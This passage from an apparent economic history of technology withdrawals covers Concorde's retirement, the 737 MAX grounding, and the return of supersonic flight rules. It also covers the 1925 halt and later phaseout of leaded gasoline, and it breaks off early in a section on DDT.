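Concorde went into service, but by then it had lost most of its market. In the late 1960s sixteen airlines held options on more than 70 aircraft. Pan American and TWA dropped theirs on 31 January 1973, and nearly all the others followed. Concorde carried about 100 passengers, burned roughly as much fuel on an Atlantic crossing as a jumbo jet carrying four times as many people, and could not cross the Pacific without stopping. Oil prices then quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74. The FAA also banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973, which ruled out fast flights between New York and Los Angeles and left Concorde with ocean routes.

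The manufacturers built 20 Concordes, including prototypes and test aircraft, and stopped in 1979. Fourteen entered airline service, the first in January 1976. Air France and British Airways, both state-owned at the time, took seven each.

The British and French governments never recovered the development cost of more than £1 billion, and they did not ask the airlines to repay it. The British government wrote off what British Airways owed for its Concordes. It also paid for the manufacturers' support and took most of any operating surplus, until the airline paid about £16.5 million in the early 1980s to end the arrangement. British Airways then found that its passengers, whose employers often bought the tickets, thought the fare was higher than it was, so it raised the fare. In good years it reported operating profits of tens of millions of pounds. Air France did less well and cut its scheduled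 Concorde service until only the New York route remained.

These profits show that Concorde was worth flying for an airline that had got the aircraft cheaply, but not that it was worth building. Its benefit lay between the exit threshold and the much higher entry threshold.

### The crash of 25 July 2000 and the return to service

On 25 July 2000 an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris for New York ran over a strip of metal that had fallen from another airliner, and a tyre burst. A 4.5-kilogram piece of the tyre hit the left wing, and a fuel tank ruptured. The leaking fuel caught fire, and both engines on that side lost power. According to the investigators' preliminary findings, reported by Learmount in the trade publication Flight International, the tyre burst 1,600 metres into the take-off run, 400 metres after the aircraft had reached the speed beyond which it could not safely stop.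 The aircraft crashed in the town of Gonesse, killing 100 passengers, nine crew and four people on the ground, according to *Accident to the Concorde registered F-BTSC operated by Air France*, the report by the French accident investigation bureau (BEA).

The 2000 crash was Concorde's first fatal accident, but the fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights in 24 years, so its clean record had always been weak evidence of safety. An airliner with ten fatal crashes per million flights, many times the rate of an ordinary jet, would still have had about a 40 percent chance of completing 90,000 flights without one. There had been warnings. Concorde's tyres had burst or deflated 57 times since 1976, and in six of those cases debris had pierced a fuel tank, though without causing a fire.

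Learmount, Doyle and Moxon reported that after the crash Air France stopped flying Concorde at once on the orders of the French transport minister, while British Airways resumed flights the next day. British Airways continued for three weeks, until it learned that the authorities were about to act. On 16 August the French and British investigators recommended suspending the airworthiness certificates, without which an airliner may not fly, and the authorities agreed. The investigators reasoned that a burst tyre was "a simple event which may recur" and that it had led to catastrophe within a very short time, leaving the crew no way to recover (BEA 2022, a later online copy of the recommendation).

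Many in the industry doubted that Concorde would return, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000), but Mike Jeffrey, British Airways' director of flight operations, said he could not think of a grounded aircraft type that had not flown again. Engineers lined the fuel tanks with Kevlar so that a punctured tank would leak slowly. They armoured the wiring near the wheels, and Michelin supplied a tyre that would not shed large pieces. British Airways put the cost of its safety work at about £17 million. The authorities restored Concorde's airworthiness certificates in September 2001, and British Airways and Air France resumed flights to New York on 7 November.

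### Why the airlines retired Concorde

On 10 April 2003 British Airways and Air France announced that they would retire Concorde. British Airways blamed falling passenger revenue and rising maintenance costs, and Air France gave much the same reasons, but neither blamed the crash. Airbus, which had inherited the manufacturers' duty to support the aircraft, said that the ageing fleet would need more maintenance and that it would end its support. Air France flew its last passengers on 31 May and British Airways on 24 October.

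As with American reactor orders, the decline in Concorde sales began before the accident. Sales had collapsed 27 years earlier, but British Airways was still running its flights at a profit when the crash happened. The crash therefore cannot have ended demand for new Concordes, but it could have ended the service.

The airlines' behaviour is evidence against the simple claim that the crash at Gonesse ended Concorde. After the crash, they looked at the cost of repairs and decided to pay. By April 2003 they could not get that money back, so it gave them no reason to quit, and their yearly income or costs must have turned out worse than they expected. Demand was weaker than they had expected. The technology boom that had filled expensive seats was over, the attacks of 11 September 2001 came eight weeks before Concorde returned to service, and the invasion of Iraq began three weeks before the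 airlines announced its retirement. Business travellers also deserted the front cabins of ordinary aircraft, so at least part of Concorde's loss of passengers was unrelated to the crash.

The crash may still have driven away some of Concorde's customers. Regular passengers had to travel other ways during the fifteen months it was grounded, and British Airways was by then putting flat beds in business class, which made a seven-hour crossing more comfortable. Nobody knows how many would have come back in a better year for air travel.

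Age is a weaker explanation for Concorde's retirement than it seems. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Aérospatiale / BAC Concorde 101 F-BTSC* lists the crashed aircraft as built in 1975, with 11,989 flight hours and 4,873 flights. A modern long-haul jet that flies 4,500 hours a year passes that number of hours in under three years. Supersonic flight is harder on an airframe, because friction with the air heats the skin, but the main difficulty in keeping the aging Concordes flying was probably making spare parts, and employing engineers who understood them, for a fleet of 12.

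The cost of supporting Concorde hardly depended on how many aircraft were flying, so Air France and British Airways relied on each other to share it. Suppose, with invented figures, that support costs 30 a year, split equally, and that each airline earns 20 before paying its share. Each makes a profit of 5. A slump then cuts Air France's earnings to 12 and British Airways' to 18. Air France now loses 3 a year and quits. British Airways would still make 3 if the cost were shared, but paying all 30 itself it loses 12, so it quits too, without having copied Air France or changed its mind about the aircraft. The two airlines did announce their decisions on the same day. When Richard Branson, the owner of Virgin Atlantic, offered to take over British Airways' Concordes, the airline refused, and he could not have kept them certified without Airbus.

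Concorde was retired mainly because demand fell and Airbus withdrew its support. The crash probably brought retirement forward by some years, partly because regular passengers got out of the habit of flying on Concorde and perhaps partly because Airbus became more cautious about an old aircraft. Without the crash, the 2003 slump would still have hit a tiny fleet that nobody could replace.

### One faulty sensor and two 737 MAX crashes

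Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, a short-haul jet with new engines that burned less fuel. The MAX also needed larger engines, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher because the 737 sits low to the ground. When the nose pointed steeply upwards, the engine casings produced extra lift ahead of the wing. This pushed the nose up further and made the control column feel lighter than the rules allowed.

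Boeing corrected the feel of the 737 MAX's controls with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes it as part of a system that improves handling at certain speeds and angles. When a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilot, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

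The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor stuck at a high reading, the software pushed the nose down even in level flight. Pulling back on the column, which would have stopped a runaway stabiliser on an older 737, did not stop MCAS. Pressing the trim switch on the column did, but MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch, because the sensor still showed a steep angle. Each cycle could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, which the pilot then had to reverse.

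On 28 October 2018 this happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, after mechanics had fitted a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped the crew work out that they should cut power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. The next morning another crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta. They corrected the nose more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

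The FAA then reminded pilots of the procedure for cutting power to the stabiliser's motor and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing changed nothing. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew cut the power as instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser's hand wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died, bringing the number of deaths in the two crashes to 346.

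Using both sensors would have made the fault extremely rare. If each sensor sticks at a high reading on one flight in 100,000, software that reads a single sensor misfires that often, while software that acts only when two independent sensors agree misfires on one flight in 10 billion. Real sensors are not perfectly independent, since one bad batch or maintenance mistake can affect both, but the gain is still large. Boeing had not thought using both sensors necessary because it expected pilots to recognise the fault and respond within seconds.

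### The grounding and the conditions for return

China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash. Most other countries followed within two days, and the FAA was among the last to act, on 13 March. The American grounding lasted 20 months, the longest of any jetliner in US history, according to The Washington Times (2020).

On 18 November 2020 the FAA lifted its order, with conditions. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* sets out four changes:

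- new flight-control software, which compares the two sensors, ignores them if they disagree, pushes the nose down once instead of repeatedly, and never moves the stabiliser so far that a pilot cannot counter it with the column
- a cockpit alert when the sensors disagree
- new procedures for the crew
- new routes for some wiring near the tail, to meet a rule about keeping wires apart

Airlines also had to test each aircraft's sensors and fly it without passengers before returning it to service. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020) adds that pilots had to practise MCAS failures in a simulator. Boeing had sold the MAX partly on the promise that 737 pilots would not need simulator time. The regulators let Boeing keep MCAS but limited what it could do on its own and made sure that a pilot could overrule it.

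The Brazilian airline Gol was the first to resume passenger flights with the 737 MAX, in December 2020, and American Airlines followed at the end of that month. European regulators cleared the aircraft in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not fly it again until January 2023.

### Orders and deliveries since

Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, when the pandemic had also reduced air travel. Many contracts let a buyer cancel without penalty once Boeing was a year late, so some customers may have cancelled more because of the fall in demand than because of concerns about the aircraft. Ryanair ordered 75 more within weeks of the FAA's decision to let the MAX fly again. United Airlines ordered 200 in 2021, and Ryanair signed for up to 300 of the largest version in 2023.

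Boeing had also kept building the MAX for most of 2019. About 450 finished aircraft were waiting for customers when the grounding ended, according to Business Traveler's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020), and they make the early recovery in the table appear faster than the recovery in production. The figures cover all versions of the 737, but from 2021 nearly all the aircraft counted were MAXs.

| Year | 737s delivered |
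|---|---|
| 2018 | 580 |
| 2019 | 127 |
| 2020 | 43 |
| 2021 | 263 |
| 2022 | 387 |
| 2023 | 396 |
| 2024 | 265 |
| 2025 | 447 |

The fall in 2024 followed another visible failure. On 5 January a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. Nobody died. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for about three weeks and capped Boeing's production at 38 a month while it inspected the factory. Airlines complained mainly about late deliveries. The accident reduced Boeing's supply of aircraft much more than it reduced airlines' demand for them.

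### Why airlines went back to one and not the other

Airlines kept the MAX but retired Concorde because they had more to lose by giving up the MAX. Safety records do not explain the difference. The MAX had two fatal crashes in roughly half a million flights, or about four per million, and Concorde had one in fewer than 100,000, or more than ten per million. Both rates were far higher than those of other jets of their day. Engineers found a specific cause and a repair that regulators accepted for each aircraft, so both returned to service.

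| | Concorde | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in service when grounded | 12 | about 390 |
| Aircraft still on order | none | about 4,600 |
| Time out of service | 15 months | 20 months in the US |
| Alternative | a seat on a subsonic jet the same day | a place in a long queue for the A320neo |
| Who paid for the repair | the airlines, in large part | Boeing, in large part |
| Outcome | retired in 2003 | 447 deliveries of 737s in 2025 |

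A manufacturer spreads the cost of a repair and later support over every aircraft it has sold or hopes to sell. If a redesign and its testing cost $500 million, that would be about $100,000 for each of the 5,000 MAXs delivered or on order, but more than $40 million for each of 12 Concordes. The actual bill for the MAX was roughly $20 billion. About $8.6 billion of that was compensation to airlines, which Boeing owed whether or not the aircraft flew again, and most of the rest was extra production cost. Boeing would have lost its main product by giving up the MAX, while Airbus lost nothing by giving up Concorde.

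Concorde was easier to replace than the MAX. Concorde passengers could instead buy a seat on a subsonic jet the same day and arrive a few hours later. An airline that gave up the MAX would have had to find hundreds of other short-haul jets. Airbus had about 6,000 of the A320 family on order at the end of 2019 and had delivered 642 that year, so at that rate a new customer faced a wait of more than nine years. The airline would also have had to retrain its pilots and mechanics, which would have been prohibitive for Southwest Airlines because it flew only 737s. Some passengers told pollsters that they would avoid the MAX, and American and United let them change flights without charge. But passengers had little influence because few people choose a flight by the type of aircraft.

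### Supersonic flight in late 2026

No airliner has flown faster than sound since Concorde's last flight in 2003, but the American government is now dismantling the rule that confined Concorde's supersonic flights to the oceans. The 1973 ban limits speed regardless of how much noise reaches the ground. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers at the time could not agree on an acceptable level of sonic boom, so the agency prohibited all booms.

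In June 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The agency missed the December deadline and published its proposal on 2 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the public had until 17 August to comment, and the order calls for final noise standards by June 2027. The proposal would let civil aircraft fly faster than sound over land if the boom at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 psf. The booms in Oklahoma City averaged about twelve times that limit, and Concorde's was about eighteen times the limit.

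One way to meet the limit is to fly only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air at cruising height, so at modest supersonic speeds the shock waves bend upwards before they reach the ground. This works only up to about Mach 1.3 (1.3 times the speed of sound), and less in some weather, so an airliner designed to cruise at Mach 1.7 would have to slow down over land.

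Congress could also repeal the ban. The House passed a bill to do so on 24 March 2026, and in July a Senate committee sent its own version to the full chamber, as AviationPros reported in *Boom Supersonic-Friendly US Senate Bill Advances to Floor Debate* (2026). In August the FAA eased the environmental review of some supersonic test flights. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the agency did so without a comment period and that unusual cases may still need a full assessment.

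Popular Science's main objection is that the government is changing the rule before it has asked people on the ground. NASA had Lockheed Martin build the X-59 to find out how much noise people would accept. Its long, thin nose spreads out the shock waves, so that people below should hear a thump about as loud as a car door closing. The plane first flew on 28 October 2025, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Supersonicul „silențios” al NASA traversează pentru prima dată SUA* (2026), and first broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026, according to NASA (2026). By the start of November it had flown more than 40 times and reached Mach 1.53, but NASA had not yet measured the noise on the ground, or flown it over towns and surveyed the residents.

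Boom Supersonic, of Colorado, is the company closest to building a new supersonic airliner. Its planned aircraft, Overture, would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. In early 2025, Boom's small test aircraft flew supersonically without an audible boom on the ground. Rolls-Royce withdrew as engine supplier in 2022 and other large engine makers declined, so Boom is making its own engine. New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026) describes the first run of the engine's core on 21 November 2026. To help pay for the airliner, Boom first wants to sell gas turbines with the same core for data centres, but a customer for 29 turbines worth $1.25 billion withdrew in September.

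Boom counts 130 orders and pre-orders for its Overture airliner from United, American and Japan Airlines, about as many as the American SST had and more than Concorde ever did. These agreements are conditional, like the earlier options. The airlines have paid non-refundable deposits of undisclosed size and can decide whether to buy once the aircraft is ready. UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* reports that Boom's factory in North Carolina has stood mostly idle since its completion in 2024. Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, expects the aircraft to miss Boom's 2029 target, and in March he gave it about an even chance of ever entering service.

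## Leaded gasoline: a halt that failed in 1925 and a phaseout that lasted

The supplier of leaded gasoline in the United States withdrew it in May 1925, after the lead additive killed workers who made it, but put it back on sale in 1926. The US government began a gradual phaseout in the 1970s, and other countries followed. Algeria was the last to end sales, in 2021.

The additive tetraethyl lead prevents knock, which is premature burning of fuel. Knock limits how much an engine can compress the fuel, and so how much power it produces. A fuel's resistance to knock is its octane. In December 1921, a General Motors laboratory under Thomas Midgley found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped knock, at a cost of about a penny. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923. In 1924, General Motors, the chemical company DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey joined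 forces in the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive under a name that left out the word "lead".

### The poisonings of 1924

In October 1924 workers at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, began to hallucinate and convulse. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?* (1985), report that five of the 49 men in the tetraethyl lead section died within days and 35 others fell severely ill. Kovarik, in *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (2005), counts seven deaths and 33 men in hospital, also 40 in total. The men had to open the reaction vessels between batches and press out half-molten lead with shovels and boots. DuPont engineers who visited a month earlier had thought the precautions grossly inadequate, but workers had also died at DuPont's own plant and in Dayton, Ohio.

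New York City, Philadelphia and other cities and states banned leaded gasoline. The Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. When it ended, the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales until a committee of medical scientists had investigated.

The Bayway disaster proved that making the concentrated additive was dangerous, but it was much weaker evidence on whether a few grams per gallon would harm motorists, garage workers and people living beside busy roads. The companies could respond to the scandal by making their factories safer, but that would not resolve the harder question of public exposure.

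### What the committee's study could show

The committee had about seven months. It studied 252 men in Dayton and Cincinnati:

| Group | Men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
| Drivers using unleaded gasoline | 36 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling unleaded gasoline | 21 |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 |

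Some of the men had damaged red blood cells, but none had the outward signs of lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use.

A study of 134 exposed men could rule out an epidemic of obvious poisoning among men who had worked with the fuel for up to two years, but little else. If leaded gasoline had made one man in a hundred seriously ill in that time, the study would still have had a 26 percent chance of finding no case. The study included no children, whom lead harms most, and no test that would have detected a small loss of learning ability. The comparison men also lived in cities where leaded gasoline had been on sale, so they may have taken in some of the lead.

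The estimate of the public's exposure was worse. It relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory in which 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine, 15 percent went into the oil, and 15 percent left in the exhaust. Kovarik objects that an engine stores lead only at first. If all the lead except the oil's share eventually reached the air, emissions were nearly six times as high as the test suggested.

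The committee knew its study was limited. It warned that wider use might create a hazard it had not seen, perhaps a slow and less obvious disease, and urged Congress to pay for continued research under the Surgeon General.

### Who held the evidence in the 1920s

Congress never paid for that research. The Ethyl Corporation took over the studies through its medical director, Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory dominated the field for about forty years. Kehoe held that lead occurred naturally in the body and did no harm below a threshold of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children.

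Industry had also controlled the evidence before the deaths. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, and the contract eventually required the bureau to get Ethyl's approval before publishing anything. The bureau cleared the fuel the day after the fifth Bayway victim died. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, noted that the bureau had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up.

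Control of the evidence mattered so much because most public health officials thought the critics had to prove harm. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, told the conference that nothing in the big cities' health statistics would justify a ban. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson thought makers should have to show that such a substance was harmless before anyone could sell it. Requiring critics to prove harm meant that a lack of research favoured the product, and only its sellers were funding research.

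The companies also told the conference that they had no substitute. Kovarik shows that they knew of several, including benzene blends, which oil companies were already selling, and alcohol, which other countries used. It is less clear whether refiners could have supplied the whole country with those fuels as cheaply. Midgley had calculated in 1923 that leaded gasoline could earn about $36 million a year, and alcohol, which anyone could distil, offered no such profit.

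Sales resumed in 1926, and within a few years nearly all American gasoline contained lead. New York City kept its ban for more than three years. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of later research, worldwide use peaked in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Cars that could not use leaded fuel

The Clean Air Act of December 1970 required a 90 percent cut in carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel from new cars. Carmakers responded with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust system whose platinum surfaces turn these pollutants into less harmful gases. Lead coats the platinum and ruins it. Most new American cars had converters from the 1975 model year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required larger filling stations to stock unleaded gasoline for them.

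General Motors, which had invented leaded gasoline, now needed it off the market. It had sold its interest in Ethyl in 1962, after several years of work on converters. Each new car needed unleaded gasoline until it was scrapped, whatever its owner thought about lead. Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, attribute a large part of the eventual fall in lead to this replacement of older cars.

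### Proving harm, and how much proof to ask for

The EPA also wanted to limit lead to protect health. It first proposed a rule in February 1972, when few published studies supported one. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recounts that the official who drafted the rule struggled to find scientists willing to support it publicly.

The EPA issued limits in 1973, and the Ethyl Corporation sued. A three-judge panel struck them down in 1974, but the full appeals court restored them in 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. Congress then wrote that reading into the law, which came to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. This standard was much weaker than Henderson's rule, because the EPA still had to produce evidence of danger. But the agency no longer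 had to wait until people were visibly ill.

Researchers outside Kehoe's circle supplied that evidence. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, which meant that the "normal" levels in Kehoe's work already reflected contamination. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren. The more lead the teeth held, the worse the children did at school, even after allowing for social background. Industry-backed critics accused Needleman of manipulating his data, but official inquiries cleared him.

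A national health survey in the late 1970s provided a further test, because gasoline sales rise every summer. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) shows that Americans' blood lead rose and fell with the season's gasoline lead and declined with it over the years. In experiments, researchers also traced lead from gasoline into blood by using lead with a distinctive mix of isotopes. Gasoline accounted for about half of the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s, and the rest came from sources such as paint and the solder in food cans. Average blood lead in children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, although better cans and less lead paint must have contributed.

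### The limits and their price

| Date | Limit on lead (grams per gallon) | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 (1982 for small refineries) | 0.50 | average of all gasoline, leaded and unleaded |
| November 1982 | 1.10 | leaded gasoline |
| July 1985 | 0.50 | leaded gasoline |
| January 1986 | 0.10 | leaded gasoline |
| January 1996 | sale banned | fuel for road vehicles |

The 1982 limit was tighter than the one before it, although it looks looser. Under the old rule, a refinery that made half its gasoline without lead could put 1.0 gram of lead in each leaded gallon, and one that made four-fifths without lead could put in 2.5 grams. Unleaded sales therefore did not reduce the total amount of lead allowed.

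Lead use still fell more slowly than the EPA had forecast, partly because the lower price of leaded gasoline tempted drivers to put it into about 16 percent of the cars that needed unleaded. EPA (1985) announced the cut to 0.10 grams in March of that year. At that level leaded gasoline would cost more to make than unleaded, and the agency expected the price difference to shrink or reverse.

Schwartz and colleagues estimated what the rule would do in 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars:

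| Effect in 1986 | Value |
|---|---|
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's health | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits (rounded separately) | 1,924 |
| Extra refining cost | 608 |
| Net benefit | 1,316 |

Lead corrodes exhaust systems and spark plugs, so maintenance savings alone exceeded the cost. These savings were only about $17 a year for a car driven 10,000 miles, and a driver comparing prices at the pump could easily overlook them.

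The figure for children is low because it includes only about $3,500 in medical care and extra teaching for each of the 172,000 children whom the rule was expected to keep below 25 micrograms per decilitre. It leaves out lasting damage and children who were already below that level, though researchers now think that no level of lead is safe.

Schwartz and colleagues also estimated $5.9 billion in benefits from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, mostly from avoided deaths, valued at $1 million each. The EPA did not rely on this estimate because the studies linking lead with blood pressure were too new. It did not need the estimate, since the other benefits were already more than three times the cost.

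The agency stopped short of a ban in 1985 to protect older engines, which needed a little lead to keep their exhaust valves from wearing into their seats. *Air Pollution* (1986), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office, puts the amount needed at 0.04 to 0.07 grams a gallon.

### Trading lead rights

From late 1982 until the end of 1987, refineries could trade the right to use lead. For example, if two refineries each made 100 million gallons of leaded gasoline under the limit of 1.10 grams per gallon, each could use 110 million grams of lead. If one could replace lead for one cent a gram and the other for four cents, the first could use only 80 million grams and sell the rights to the other 30 million for 2.5 cents a gram. Both would gain, and together they would save $900,000 without adding any lead to the air. From 1985, refineries could also cut lead early and bank the unused rights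 for later use. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, estimate that trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars, and find that banking sped up the phasedown.

Kerr and Newell asked whether trading changed which refineries bought new equipment. They followed 378 refineries from 1971 to 1995 and recorded when each installed isomerization, a process that rearranges the molecules of light gasoline to raise its octane without lead. A 10 percent tightening of the lead rules was associated with a rise of about 40 percent in the adoption rate. Refineries that could comply cheaply were always more likely to install the process than high-cost refineries, but the gap was wider when refineries could trade lead rights. High-cost refineries bought rights instead of equipment, as economic theory predicts.

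The evidence on trading is weaker than the evidence on strictness. Kerr and Newell had no data on each refinery's costs or on the price of lead rights, so they used the trades of 114 refineries to infer which refineries were natural sellers. They also had to compare different periods, and the end of oil price controls in 1981 caused many small refineries to close. But when they tried other dates for the change in behaviour, the best fit was the end of 1987, when trading stopped.

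Trading also helped politically. Environmental Defense Fund (2011), an advocacy group that campaigned for the phaseout, says that the lead and oil industries tried to reverse it in 1978, 1982 and 1985. The Reagan administration, which had promised to relax regulation, might have loosened the limits in 1982. According to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the trading scheme, refiners who had already paid for unleaded capacity wanted the same rules for everyone rather than deregulation, and trading gave small refineries an affordable way to comply.

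### The rest of the world

The European Union banned most leaded gasoline in 2000. In 2001, 25 sub-Saharan African countries agreed at Dakar to phase it out, and they had done so by 2006. The World Bank had estimated that health care savings alone would be more than ten times the cost of switching.

The additive's makers continued to resist the phaseout in the remaining markets. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline for controlling other environmental pollutants*, a study of New Zealand, describes newspaper advertisements in which the British manufacturer Octel linked unleaded gasoline with cancer. The energy minister began to waver in late 1994, but New Zealand went ahead with the phaseout. Octel later became Innospec, which pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying the additive. Algeria's filling stations stopped selling leaded gasoline in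 July 2021.

### Why the second stop held

Substitutes for lead already existed in 1925, so they alone cannot explain why the later phaseout lasted. By the 1980s, motorists could buy unleaded gasoline at nearly every filling station, and tens of millions of cars needed it. Going back to lead would have meant ruining those cars' catalytic converters or giving up the limits on other exhaust pollutants. Refiners had also invested in equipment that made octane without lead, so the entry and exit thresholds that keep an owner using an expensive machine now discouraged a return to the additive.

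Measurements of the harm made it harder to argue for a return to leaded gasoline. After 1926, anyone who doubted the fuel's safety had to ask Ethyl for the data, but by 1985 a national survey had linked lead in gasoline to lead in children's blood. The rules also applied to every refiner. In 1925 one company, Ethyl, had suspended its own sales and could resume them once a committee raised no objection. Under the EPA's limits, no refiner could undercut the others by going back to cheap lead, and each had reason to want its competitors held to the same limit.

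The catalytic converter probably mattered most in the United States, where it created the market for unleaded fuel before the health evidence was strong. It was not essential everywhere, since African countries phased out leaded gasoline while many of their cars were old and had no converters. By then, most of the world's refineries ordinarily produced unleaded gasoline.

### Lead in aviation gasoline

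The American ban of 1996 did not cover aircraft, and small piston-engined aeroplanes still burn leaded fuel. The "LL" in the usual grade, 100LL, stands for "low lead", but the fuel may contain up to 2.12 grams of lead a gallon, about as much as the average gallon of road gasoline in 1973. High octane prevents knock, which can destroy an aircraft engine in flight. Aircraft whose engines need the highest octane make up about 30 percent of the piston fleet but burn about 70 percent of its fuel. A lower-octane unleaded fuel suits most of the other aircraft, but many small airports have only one gasoline tank and fill it with the grade that every aircraft can use.

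In October 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from piston-engine aircraft endangers public health. These aircraft account for about 70 percent of the lead still entering American air. The finding obliges the agency to write emission standards, but it does not ban the fuel. A 2024 law requires airports that sold the leaded aviation fuel 100LL in 2022 to keep selling it until the end of 2030, unless an approved unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston aircraft becomes available there sooner.

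The Federal Aviation Administration approved a high-octane unleaded fuel, G100UL, for nearly all piston aeroplanes in 2022, but some owners reported damage to paint and sealant, and the manufacturer Cirrus advised against using it in its aircraft. As of 2026, leaded aviation gasoline is still legal and in general use in the United States. The government and the industry aim to replace it by the end of 2030, and California will ban its sale from 2031.

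## DDT: banned on farms, brought back against malaria

An EPA order banning the use of the insecticide DDT on American crops took effect at the end of 1972. DDT was still allowed for killing insects that carry disease, an exemption like the one for leaded gasoline in small aircraft. Some countries that had stopped using DDT against malaria later returned to it because mosquitoes had become resistant to its replacement.

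The United States began making DDT in large quantities during the Second World War to fight typhus and malaria. It was cheap, killed many kinds of insect and kept working long after spraying. After 1945, farmers, foresters and householders also began using it.

### The decline before the ban

American use was 58 million pounds in 1950 and peaked at 79 million in 1959. EPA's *DDT* (1975), a review that Congress requested, gives these figures in millions of pounds:

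| Year | Used in the United States | Exported |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 79 | 76 |
| 1960 | 70 | 87 |
| 1961 | 64 | 104 |
| 1962 | 67 | 107 |
| 1963 | 61 | 114 |
| 1964 | 51 | 77 |
| 1965 | 53 | 90 |
| 1966 | 47 | 91 |
| 1967 | 40 | 82 |
| 1968 | 33 | 109 |
| 1969 | 30 | 82 |
| 1970 | 25 | 70 |
| 1971 (estimate) | 18 | 45 |
| 1972 (estimate) | 22 | 35 |

The last two figures for American use are probably too high. EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975) gives just under 12 million pounds for the early 1970s, and a government survey implies that farmers put about 14 million pounds on crops in 1971.

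Insect resistance was one reason for the decline. Suppose one insect in 10,000 can survive DDT, spraying kills 90 percent of the others, and offspring inherit their parents' resistance. The ratio of resistant to ordinary insects then rises tenfold with each sprayed generation. After four generations, half the insects are resistant and the farmer is wasting much of the spray. By 1972, cotton researchers had reported resistance in two caterpillars that eat cotton, the bollworm in 12 states and the tobacco budworm in seven.

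By then, cotton growers used more than 80 percent of the DDT sprayed in the country, and many had moved to organophosphates, a newer family of insecticides. Between 1964 and 1971, DDT use on cotton fell from 23.6 million to 13.2 million pounds, while organophosphate use rose from 15.2 million to 29.4 million. This was mostly replacement discontinuance, and farmers had little sunk cost in DDT to discourage them from switching.

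Price helps explain who kept using DDT. In 1971 and 1972, spraying an acre once with a DDT mixture cost about $1.30 throughout the Southeast. Spraying with parathion, an organophosphate, cost 82 cents in the region around Tennessee and Mississippi, where only about a fifth of cotton farms still used DDT. Parathion cost $1.89 in the states along the South Atlantic coast, where more than half of cotton farms still used DDT.

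### Eggshells, tumours and the hearing

Scientists had warned about DDT since the mid-1940s, but Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* (1962) made the public worry about it. The main complaint was its persistence, which had once made it attractive. Often half of the DDT applied was still in the soil ten years later. DDT dissolves in fat, so animals store it, and it builds up as larger animals eat smaller ones. Between 1963 and 1969, four official committees recommended phasing it out.

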